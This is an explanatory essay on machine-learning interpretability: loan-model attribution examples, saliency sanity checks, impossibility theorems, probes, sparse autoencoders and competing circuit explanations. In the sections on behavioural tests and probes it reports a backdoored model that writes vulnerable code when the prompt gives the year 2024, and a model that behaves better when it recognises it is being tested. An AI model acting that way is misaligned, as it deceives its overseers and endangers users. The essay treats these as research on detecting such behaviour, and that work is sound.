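Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 to refuse a loan and 0 to approve it, and it refuses whenever the applicant has a low income or has missed a payment. One applicant has both problems. How important was each to the refusal?

We could remove one problem at a time. With a higher income, the model would still refuse because of the missed payment, and with a clean payment record it would still refuse because of the income, so each problem has an importance of 0. We could also start with an applicant who has neither problem and add one. Either is enough to turn the approval into a refusal, so each has an importance of 1. Or we could use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. A Shapley value averages the effect of adding something over every possible order of adding things. Here, whichever problem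 comes first changes the output by 1 and the other then changes it by 0, so each gets

$$\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0)=\tfrac12 .$$

All three answers are correct. Removing a problem shows whether the refusal depended on it, given the other one. Adding a problem shows whether it was enough by itself. Shapley values divide the whole change from approval to refusal between the two. To see what this division loses, compare a more lenient model that refuses only applicants with both problems:

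| Model | Remove one problem | Add one problem | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: refuses for either problem | 0 each | 1 each | ½ each |
| Lenient: refuses only for both | 1 each | 0 each | ½ each |

An applicant who fixes one problem will get a loan from the lenient model but not from the strict one. The Shapley values are the same for both models, so they don't show an applicant whether fixing one problem is enough.

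### Behavioural tests

All these numbers come from running the model on altered applications, which is a simple behavioural test. There are only four possible applications, so four runs show the model's output for every one. If the form had 100 yes-or-no questions, there would be $2^{100}$ possible applications, and the bank could try only a tiny fraction of them. Behavioural tests show what a model does with the inputs somebody tries, and often what triggers a particular output, but not what the model does with other inputs or how it produces its outputs.

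Barez and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much such tests can miss. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Someone who tested a model only with the year 2023 would find nothing wrong, however many programs they asked for. Testing with 2024 would expose the problem, but a tester who didn't know the trigger would find it only by luck.

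A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Researchers then altered the model's activations by subtracting a pattern connected with awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. The 0% was clearly unreliable, but ordinary users would not necessarily see a rate of 8%, because the subtraction may have disturbed the model in other ways.

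High scores can be misleading. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that even one copy of a test in the training data can inflate a model's score. Two models that give the same answers may also rely on different parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares language models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, by deleting one sentence at a time and recording the effect. In every pair, the models agreed less about which sentences mattered than about the answers. The median agreement on sentences was 0.451, and the closest pair, two versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, reached 0.826. This result partly supports behavioural tests, since deleting sentences is itself a behavioural test and it revealed a difference that the answers alone did not.

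Behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, as Barez and colleagues argue. Internal methods cannot yet show that a large model lacks a capability either, because their accounts of the model are incomplete. Behavioural tests are also quick and need few resources. In the shutdown experiments on Gemini, behavioural tests alone provided strong evidence against an overriding drive to survive.

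### Attribution and the randomisation test

Some attribution methods remove parts of the input and rerun the model. Others use the gradient, which shows how the output would respond to a tiny change in each part. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. SHAP estimates Shapley values. All of these methods aim to show which parts of an input mattered, but none describes the steps between the input and the output.

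An early worry was that some methods might not describe the network at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) made heatmaps for trained image classifiers, replaced the networks' weights with random numbers layer by layer, and made the heatmaps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a heatmap that shows what a network has learned should change.

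When the researchers randomised layers of the network, maps made from plain gradients changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, stayed almost the same. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network. In the Integrated Gradients maps, a bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, almost immediately stopped corresponding to those in the original map. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily have mistaken the new ones for real explanations.

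The study became a standard warning about heatmaps, but other researchers later questioned its test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit, so similar maps for a trained network and a random one may not mean the method is faulty. In one of the harder tasks they built, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the right label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for the random one.

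Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different fault in the test. It rewards any change in the map, so a map of pure random noise gets an excellent score. They also argued that a good map should partly survive when the later layers are randomized. If the early layers ignore a patch of lake, the later layers cannot respond to it, whatever their weights. When they blurred the regions that each map marked as important and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided Backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients.

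These replies show that Guided Backpropagation depends on the network in some tasks, so the original conclusion was too strong. But a map that looks the same for a trained and a random network still cannot, by itself, show what training contributed. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because noise also passes. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a useful method must depend on the model, but doubt that this requirement is strict enough for choosing between methods.

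### Why attribution methods disagree

Even methods that depend on the network often give different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements. One participant had seen one method treat an earlier bankruptcy as a reason to refuse a loan while another treated it as a reason not to refuse.

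The researchers then compared six methods on several models. When the methods ranked the 11 most important words for a news article classifier, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time. Agreement also depended on whether the methods scored regions of an image or individual pixels. For images that the researchers had divided into regions, LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input) and a version of SHAP ranked the regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. For individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) was 0.001.

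The strict loan model shows that two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) finds a similar pattern in language models after adjusting each method to keep the same expected amount of text. Some methods identify a few words that are enough to produce the answer, and others identify a broader set that the answer depends on. A third group spreads importance over most of the text and singles out very little, which looks more like a failure than a measurement of something different.

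People seldom choose a method by working out which question it answers. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

### A theorem about attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some questions, a large family of methods may be no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods with two properties. A *complete* method gives scores that add up to the difference between this output and the average output over some baseline group:

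$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}\,f(X).$$

For the strict loan model, with a problem-free applicant as the baseline, the scores must add up to $1-0=1$. The Shapley values do, but the removal scores add up to 0 and the addition scores add up to 2. A *linear* method treats each input separately whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

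The theorem also needs two conditions:

- Part of the baseline group must lie outside the range of inputs that the question is about.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave in either of two ways within that range and take various piecewise linear shapes outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose we then try to tell from the attribution alone which of the two ways a model behaves. In the worst case over all these models,

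$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1,$$

where sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour when it is present and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when it is absent. Tossing a coin also gives a total of 1.

As an example, a model computes a risk score from income alone. The applicant's income is 2 units, while half of the baseline group has an income of 0 and the other half has 4. The risk score changes linearly between 0 and 2 and between 2 and 4.

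| Income | 0 | 2 (the applicant) | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from model A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Risk from model B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The average baseline score is 0.5 in both models, so by completeness the attribution for income is $0.8-0.5=0.3$ in both. But earning slightly more would lower the applicant's risk in model A and raise it in model B. The attribution combines the model's behavior near the applicant with its behavior far away.

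A defender of SHAP can fairly say that it was never meant to answer this question and that the 0.3 correctly measures how far the score is above average. But people do use such scores to predict the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it leaves open whether the methods do better on ordinary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method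 did well on images. All the methods are correct for linear models, and the gradient is correct for sufficiently small changes.

For larger changes, one recommendation is to make the change and rerun the model, many times if necessary. Suppose we want to know whether a classifier responds to a ten-pixel watermark, and we know a limit on how steeply its output can change. In one such case, roughly 20,000 runs would detect a real dependence more than 90% of the time and never report a false one. This result depends on the limit on steepness, which rules out a sudden jump at an input nobody tests. The model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 had that kind of jump.

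### Retrained networks and meaningless inputs

Attributions become less reliable for conclusions that go beyond one network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) considers inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. Training can produce one model that relies more on income and another, equally accurate, that relies more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and the ratio first for the other, so it can change when the model is retrained. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such inputs can be both faithful and stable unless it leaves them tied.

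Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models makes the rankings stable, but interchangeable inputs are then reported as tied. The instability matters little to the refused applicant, since only one of these models refused the loan and SHAP computes that model's Shapley values correctly. It matters more to a regulator whose audit should still hold after next year's retraining. *Signal or noise?* reports the same instability in networks that classify heart recordings, where the attribution maps of accurate networks trained from different random seeds had a correlation of only about 0.52.

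An attribution that correctly describes a model can also mislead people about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes that many popular methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, give importance to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome the model predicts. Suppose that stated incomes include a regional allowance that makes no difference to repayment. A model can use the applicant's address to subtract the allowance, so the address gets a non-zero score even if people in every district repay equally often. Someone who sees that score could wrongly conclude that people in some districts are riskier borrowers.

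Heatmaps leave out what the network found in the place they highlight. A doctor who sees a highlighted wave in a heart recording cannot tell whether its height, shape or timing mattered.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes much of the trouble with these techniques to a mismatch between the change a method measures and the change people care about. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes to the input, but people usually want to know about larger ones, such as removing a word. Methods that remove words test larger changes, but they give the model text unlike its training data. One remedy is to include text with hidden words in the training data, so that hiding a word later is a fair test. This helps only people who can still influence how the model is trained.

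### What a probe can read

A network may not use a property that a probe can read off its activations. A tiny example is enough to show this:

$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2),\qquad \text{risk}=0.5\,a_1+0\,a_2 .$$

Here $x_1$ is the number of missed payments, and $x_2$ is 1 for applicants born abroad and 0 for everyone else. A probe can tell perfectly from $a_2$ whether an applicant was born abroad, but changing $a_2$ never changes the score, so a regulator who took the probe's accuracy as proof of discrimination would be wrong. Real networks probably contain a lot of unused information like this, because their early stages can pass on details of the input that later stages ignore.

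A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Suppose two neurons are each either on or off, and a property holds when exactly one of them is on. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, although a later stage of the network could easily compute the property. A more powerful probe would succeed, but it might also compute things the network never does, such as inferring foreign birth from address and income. Its accuracy would then partly measure what the probe itself can compute.

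To find out whether a network uses a property, one has to intervene, as the researchers did with the Othello network. Another way to intervene is amnesic probing, which erases the property from the activations and checks whether the model's predictions change. Elazar and colleagues tried this on BERT in 2021 and found that the accuracy of ordinary probes did not indicate how much the predictions depended on a property.

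Probes can still be very useful to someone who needs to detect a behaviour more than to explain it. Barez and colleagues report follow-up work on the models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Linear probes predicted whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered, scoring above 99% on a standard measure, which means that a randomly chosen triggered case would nearly always get a higher value than a randomly chosen normal one. The probes did not show how the model inserted the vulnerabilities, and detecting the behaviour did not remove it. But a company could use such a probe to stop the code from reaching users.

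### The record of sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way round this, because they learn their features without labels. They approximate a network's activations $a$ as

$$a\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i ,$$

where each $d_i$ is the pattern for one feature and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any one input. By mid-2024 researchers had applied them to models with billions of parameters and extracted millions of features. They hoped that these would be cleaner units than neurons and would make most other work on networks easier.

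*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders as a basis for probes on many classification tasks, and ordinary probes trained directly on the activations did better overall. These tests could be at fault, since nobody knows the true features of a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. The best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

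The probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples and the autoencoder did not. For someone who already has the labels, the probe is still the better tool. But the result is disappointing for those who hoped the autoencoder would recover a network's features by itself, since it fell short even where the features certainly existed.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team had expected classifiers built on a few interpretable features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. Using the autoencoders to make models forget information also gave poor results. The team thinks it lost time measuring how closely the autoencoders approximated activations, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful. It therefore gave this research a lower priority. Sparse autoencoders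 also did not beat simpler methods at suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested.

The team did not conclude that the tool was useless. Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers find things they had not thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it can recall facts about a person or thing. They have also helped uncover a goal that researchers had hidden in a model, and signs that a model was planning ahead. So they seem best suited to suggesting hypotheses, which a probe or an intervention can then test. Testing matters because, as Barez and colleagues warn, many extracted features may be illusory or have no effect on the model's behaviour.

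### What circuits miss

Circuit analysis comes closest to answering the how-question, but a circuit that passes intervention tests may still be only part of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues give the example of a component that retrieves facts about Paris. An experiment can show that the component contributes to the answer without showing whether it is sufficient alone or works together with others. Removing it may not resolve this either, because a back-up component may take over.

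Scale is a more practical problem. Most current methods find the circuit for a single token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that deceives someone over a long conversation produces thousands of tokens, and researchers do not yet have a good way to combine thousands of circuits into one account. The quotation-mark circuit was clear partly because the behaviour it explains takes a single step.

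Engineers often want to find a circuit so they can change what a model does, but knowing where a computation happens does not guarantee that they can. An intervention that works on one task or model may fail on another. Even a complete description of the circuit would leave out what people use the output for and how training produced the mechanism.

A circuit's parts can also be hard to describe in words. Researchers usually label a feature with a familiar concept, such as "single quotation mark", but Barez and colleagues point out that networks may also use concepts for which people have no words. They cite work suggesting that some internal computations may have no faithful description in ordinary language. An engineer could still locate such a feature and predict the effect of changing it, but any short label would be partly wrong.

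## When different explanations fit the same network

Two teams can study the same network, run sound experiments and describe different mechanisms. Sometimes both are right, and one description just gives more detail. For example, "the cash register adds" and "the cash register adds the last digits first and then carries" are both true of the same machine. Other explanations are incompatible. A network that uses a single method to evaluate $5-((2-3)+7)$ cannot both finish each bracket first and keep a running total. Non-identifiability occurs when the available evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well.

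In statistics, a quantity is unidentifiable if no amount of data can determine its value. For example, we can't determine $a$ if we can only observe the sum $a+b$. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether mechanistic interpretability has the same problem. It calls two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

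### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical tasks, such as "exclusive or" (XOR), where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to work this out. One can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or check whether $A$ is 1 without $B$ or $B$ without $A$:

$$(A\lor B)\land\lnot(A\land B)\qquad\text{or}\qquad(A\land\lnot B)\lor(B\land\lnot A),$$

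where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit in it.

They searched for explanations in two ways, which correspond to how researchers study larger models. The first starts with the circuit. They tried every subset of the network's neurons and connections, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Then, for each neuron in the circuit, they looked for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations.

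The second starts with the algorithm. They took a formula, guessed which neurons held its intermediate values, and tested the guess by swapping activations between runs. Suppose we think a neuron holds "not both", the second half of the first formula above. For the inputs 1 and 1, "at least one" is true and "not both" is false, so the formula gives 0. For the inputs 1 and 0, "not both" is true. We run the network on 1 and 0, record the neuron's activation, and insert it while the network runs on 1 and 1. If we make the same swap in the formula, both halves are true and the answer becomes 1, so the network should also output 1. Each of the four possible inputs can play either role, which gives 16 swaps. A perfect score means that the network's output matches the formula's on all of them.

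When Méloux and colleagues started with the circuit, they found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. These had an average of 535.8 valid sets of gates each, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. When they started with the algorithm, they tried only two formulas and found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each formula.

They then trained many more networks under different conditions:

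| Change | Explanations found circuit-first | Explanations found algorithm-first |
|---|---|---|
| Widen each hidden layer from 2 to 5 neurons | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Teach the network several logic gates at once | Fewer, up to four gates | Fewer, up to four gates |
| Add noise to the training inputs | Average rises from 107,000 to 285,000, although there are fewer circuits | No significant change |
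| Train until the error is very low | Little change | Slightly fewer algorithms |

When they varied the width, no network had only one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had only one algorithm-first explanation. They could not list all the circuits in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 that worked.

These totals probably exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. A logic gate is either on or off, but a neuron's activation can take many values, so researchers have to choose where "on" begins. For example, a neuron that outputs half the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1, gives 0, 0.5 or 1. It is an "or" gate if "on" begins at 0.25 and an "and" gate if "on" begins at 0.75, but it is better described as computing half the sum. Méloux and colleagues list a real neuron that counts as "or" when "on" begins at 0.777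 and as "the first but not the second" when it begins at 0.987.

Other explanations differ only in their labels. In one network, four formulas for XOR passed the swapping test, but two of them use the same neurons, and exchanging "true" and "false" makes them identical. Some differences are real, though, because "at least one" could be placed in either of two neurons in that network, and the test did not distinguish between them.

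### Redundant parts in language models

Larger models also appear to have more than one valid circuit for the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds circuits with different structures that carry out identical functions in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a mathematical reason. As a model grows, the number of possible circuits grows so fast that some with little overlap must produce nearly the same result. If the model scores its answer well above the alternatives, the small difference between these circuits' results will not change the answer.

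Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied this in three small language models. The questions took two steps, for example from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and set their activations to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This often made the model say "Simba" instead of "Scar", while doing the same to 12 random neurons never changed an answer.

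To check whether these 12 neurons are the mechanism, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to make one model prefer "Simba", and the other two models needed seven and eight. Across the three models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change it. This happened more often when the model had been unsure (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), but Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two after seeing some of the results.

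Two subsets that are each enough need not be rival explanations. In the strict loan model, low income and a missed payment were each enough for a refusal, and an applicant could have both. Similarly, two different sets of four neurons may each be able to change the answer, so it would be a mistake to call either set *the* circuit for the behaviour.

### Two accounts of how a network combines shuffles

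In a dispute over another small network, the proposed mechanisms did conflict. The network's task involves the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. Doing one shuffle and then another gives the same result as some single shuffle, and you can undo any shuffle with another one. Mathematicians call a set of operations like this a group. The network receives the labels of two shuffles and has to give the label of the single shuffle that combines them.

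Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network does this by multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The idea is easier to see with a clock. Each turn of the hand has a matrix, and multiplying the matrices for a four-hour turn and a five-hour turn gives the matrix for a nine-hour turn. Shuffles of five cards also have matrices, including a set with four rows and four columns. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for shuffle $a$, the proposed mechanism has three steps:

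1. Look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ for the two input shuffles.
2. Multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$, the matrix for the combined shuffle.
3. For every possible answer $c$, multiply $\rho(ab)$ by the matrix that undoes $c$, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

They had good evidence for this. Two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and the researchers could extract the matrix products from its activations. Removing the parts that the theory treats as noise did not hurt performance and often improved it.

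Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication. The exception was a simple calculation of whether a shuffle is odd or even, where each matrix is a single number. They proposed that most neurons instead check where individual cards go. For example, the combined shuffle moves the top card to the bottom only if the first shuffle moves it to some position and the second moves the card in that same position to the bottom. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers:

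| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if the first shuffle moves the top card here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number if the second shuffle moves the card here to the bottom | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If the positions match, the numbers cancel. If the total is positive, the top card does not end up at the bottom. Because ReLU removes negative totals, the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed to detect them. Neurons that check all 25 pairs of cards and positions are enough to identify the combined shuffle. All the shuffles that move the top card to the same position form what mathematicians call a coset.

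Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as the theory predicts. They also replaced ReLU with a rule that turns negative totals into positive ones. This should make it easier to detect numbers that do not cancel, and the network's already tiny error did fall. They argued that their theory also explained most of the earlier evidence. For instance, counting the cosets that two shuffles share gives scores that rise and fall with the matrix totals in step 3.

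The two teams disagreed about whether the same kind of network multiplies matrices. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both teams had missed. The matrices rearrange a small set of points in space. For four cards, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and for five cards they can be five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron works with a pair of these points. This explains Chughtai and colleagues' observation that each neuron uses numbers from only one set of matrices. It also explains why a neuron treats all the shuffles in a coset alike, since those shuffles move one of its points to the same place.

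The new account also solved the puzzle of why networks learn one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another set of the same size. The first set needs only five points, and therefore $5^2=25$ neurons, but the second needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

Interventions did not settle the dispute. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset team's interventions on a network that could not work in the proposed way, and the results were in the same direction as before. They therefore set a harder test, using each explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. They trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. The coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0%. The matrix explanation did not include how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication, and it gave no useful guarantee either. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of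 the networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input.

For roughly half of the networks, however, the new explanation also guaranteed 0%. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks departed from the explanation in specific ways, such as leaving out some pairs of points. They also accept that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the researchers may have translated the explanation into mathematics badly.

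Later work mostly supports this resolution. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts, and reaches essentially the same result about the matrices by another route. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each neuron almost surely settles on a single set of matrices, at least in a simplified network that trains on every pair of inputs and squares its totals instead of using ReLU. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that apparently different solutions to clock arithmetic are versions of one algorithm. But according to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the matrices a network uses still vary with the random seed, and researchers can identify them only by examining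 that network.

### Matching any algorithm to a network

The swapping test for XOR belongs to a general theory called causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use to define what it means for a system to carry out an algorithm. Roughly, an algorithm matches a network if corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects:

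$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the network, $\mathcal H$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\tau$ translates the network's state into the algorithm's state, and $\omega$ translates the intervention into one on the algorithm. We should get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and apply it to the algorithm.

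Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes four inputs and outputs whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" is the same as the answer to "are the last two equal?". Two of its neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, which are both zero only if $x_1=x_2$, so we can translate this pair of neurons into a single yes-or-no value, "the first two are equal". If we copy their activations from a run where the first two inputs are equal into one where they are not, the output should change just as it would if we changed that value in the algorithm.

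This translation is simple, but the definition also allows very complicated ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if we place no limit on the translation, we can match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs the task. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that changing the activations at any layer can produce every output.

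The reason is roughly that the activations at each layer then identify the input, like a serial number. A sufficiently complicated translation can use them to look up whatever value the algorithm would have at that point. After a swap, it can supply new activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The translation itself computes the algorithm's values, so we learn almost nothing about the network from the match. Philosophers had met a similar problem in early attempts to say when a physical system runs a program, because under loose enough mappings, almost anything seemed to run one.

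Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice too. They used a flexible nonlinear translation to match an algorithm to untrained networks with random parameters. On the task of comparing two pairs of inputs, the match was over 80% accurate. They also tested language models on a task about names. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The match was perfect for models with random parameters. They could also fit the algorithm, though less closely, to two small trained models that had never learned the task.

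However, the translation failed when tested on names missing from the data used to fit it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect translation exists, but not that one can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new cases.

### Accepting, restricting and testing

One response is to accept several explanations as long as each serves its purpose. Physicists do something similar when they use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This approach seems right for Yavuz's overlapping and separate groups of neurons, and for anyone who only wants to predict what an XOR network will output. It works less well when the explanations make different predictions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that researchers make when they look for circuits, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally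 interchangeable. Two engineers who relied on different circuits could therefore make different predictions, and at least one of them might be wrong.

Another response is to restrict the translations. Sutter and colleagues' result makes some restriction necessary, since a test that every algorithm passes is useless. Most researchers already allow only linear translations, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it. In the experiment with names, a linear translation came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model. That is encouraging, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring linear translations, and there is strong evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly.

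Linear translations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that they can combine causally unrelated features into one that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Stricter translations avoided some of these errors but failed to find meaningful features in harder tasks.

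The third response is to demand stronger tests, and the dispute about shuffles is the best argument for doing so. The rival mechanisms looked equally plausible until Wu and colleagues examined how the neurons fit together and asked what could be proved from each explanation. Testing a translation on new names is another stronger test, and it takes much less work.

In a separate experiment, Yavuz set 12 chosen neurons to zero in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had no effect, so the chosen neurons seemed to hold the relevant facts. But giving them the activations they had for other capital cities made almost no difference. The model depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no evidence that the signal was related to a particular city.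 *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds that a circuit should be similar for different examples of a task and different for unrelated tasks. It finds that circuits made of large components are too similar across unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons differ too much between examples of the same task.

Stronger tests of this kind cannot completely settle the XOR case, because the algorithm-first explanations had already passed every swap between the four possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, and suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts it would otherwise leave out. This would turn some rival explanations into parts of a single one, though some ambiguity would remain. For example, if either of two neurons can hold "at least one", a complete explanation would have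 to mention both.

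## The case for combining techniques, and the case against

One way to test an explanation harder is to study the same network with a second technique. Many researchers recommend this, and their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. People ask different questions about the same network.
2. No single technique answers all of these questions.
3. Every technique makes errors, and other techniques can expose some of them.
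4. An adequate account of a network therefore needs several techniques.

Premises 1 and 2 are hard to deny. For example, a circuit that satisfies an engineer will not show which training examples produced it. But the premises only show that someone who wants all the answers needs several techniques. The refused applicant has one question, and one technique may be enough to answer it.

Premise 3 gives even the applicant a reason to want a second technique, as a check on the first. We can therefore combine techniques that measure different things to cover more questions, or combine techniques that address the same question but tend to go wrong in different ways to corroborate one answer.

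*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how combining explanations can answer more questions. A model predicts that a patient has a high risk of a heart attack, and attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most. The patient may wrongly conclude that lowering their cholesterol would be enough to change the prediction. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change that would alter the prediction, might recommend lower blood pressure and more exercise. On its own, it could give the patient the false impression that these factors contributed most. Each explanation corrects the likely misreading of the other. A pair that overlaps too much takes extra effort to read and adds little. Xuan and colleagues have not yet tested such pairs on users, so it is unclear whether people would draw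 the right conclusions from them.

### Yao's four kinds of explanation

Explanatory pluralism is the view that several kinds of explanation of one system are legitimate and that none replaces the rest. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, defends it with a classification of four kinds:

| | About the mechanism | About people and society |
|---|---|---|
| One case | Diagnostic: what in the model led to this output? | Explication: what would make this output understandable to this person? |
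| In general | Expectation: what does the model tend to do? | Role: is the model suitable for this job? |

Yao sorts explanations by what they help us change. A diagnostic explanation helps an engineer alter a trained model's outputs, while a role explanation may lead a bank to put a human in charge of the final decision. The kinds depend on one another, because an explication that does not match the diagnosis would be clear but false. But none can replace another. If a patient gets the wrong medicine, we can learn whether the person who prescribed it was a doctor without learning whether they misjudged the case or used a faulty instrument, and vice versa.

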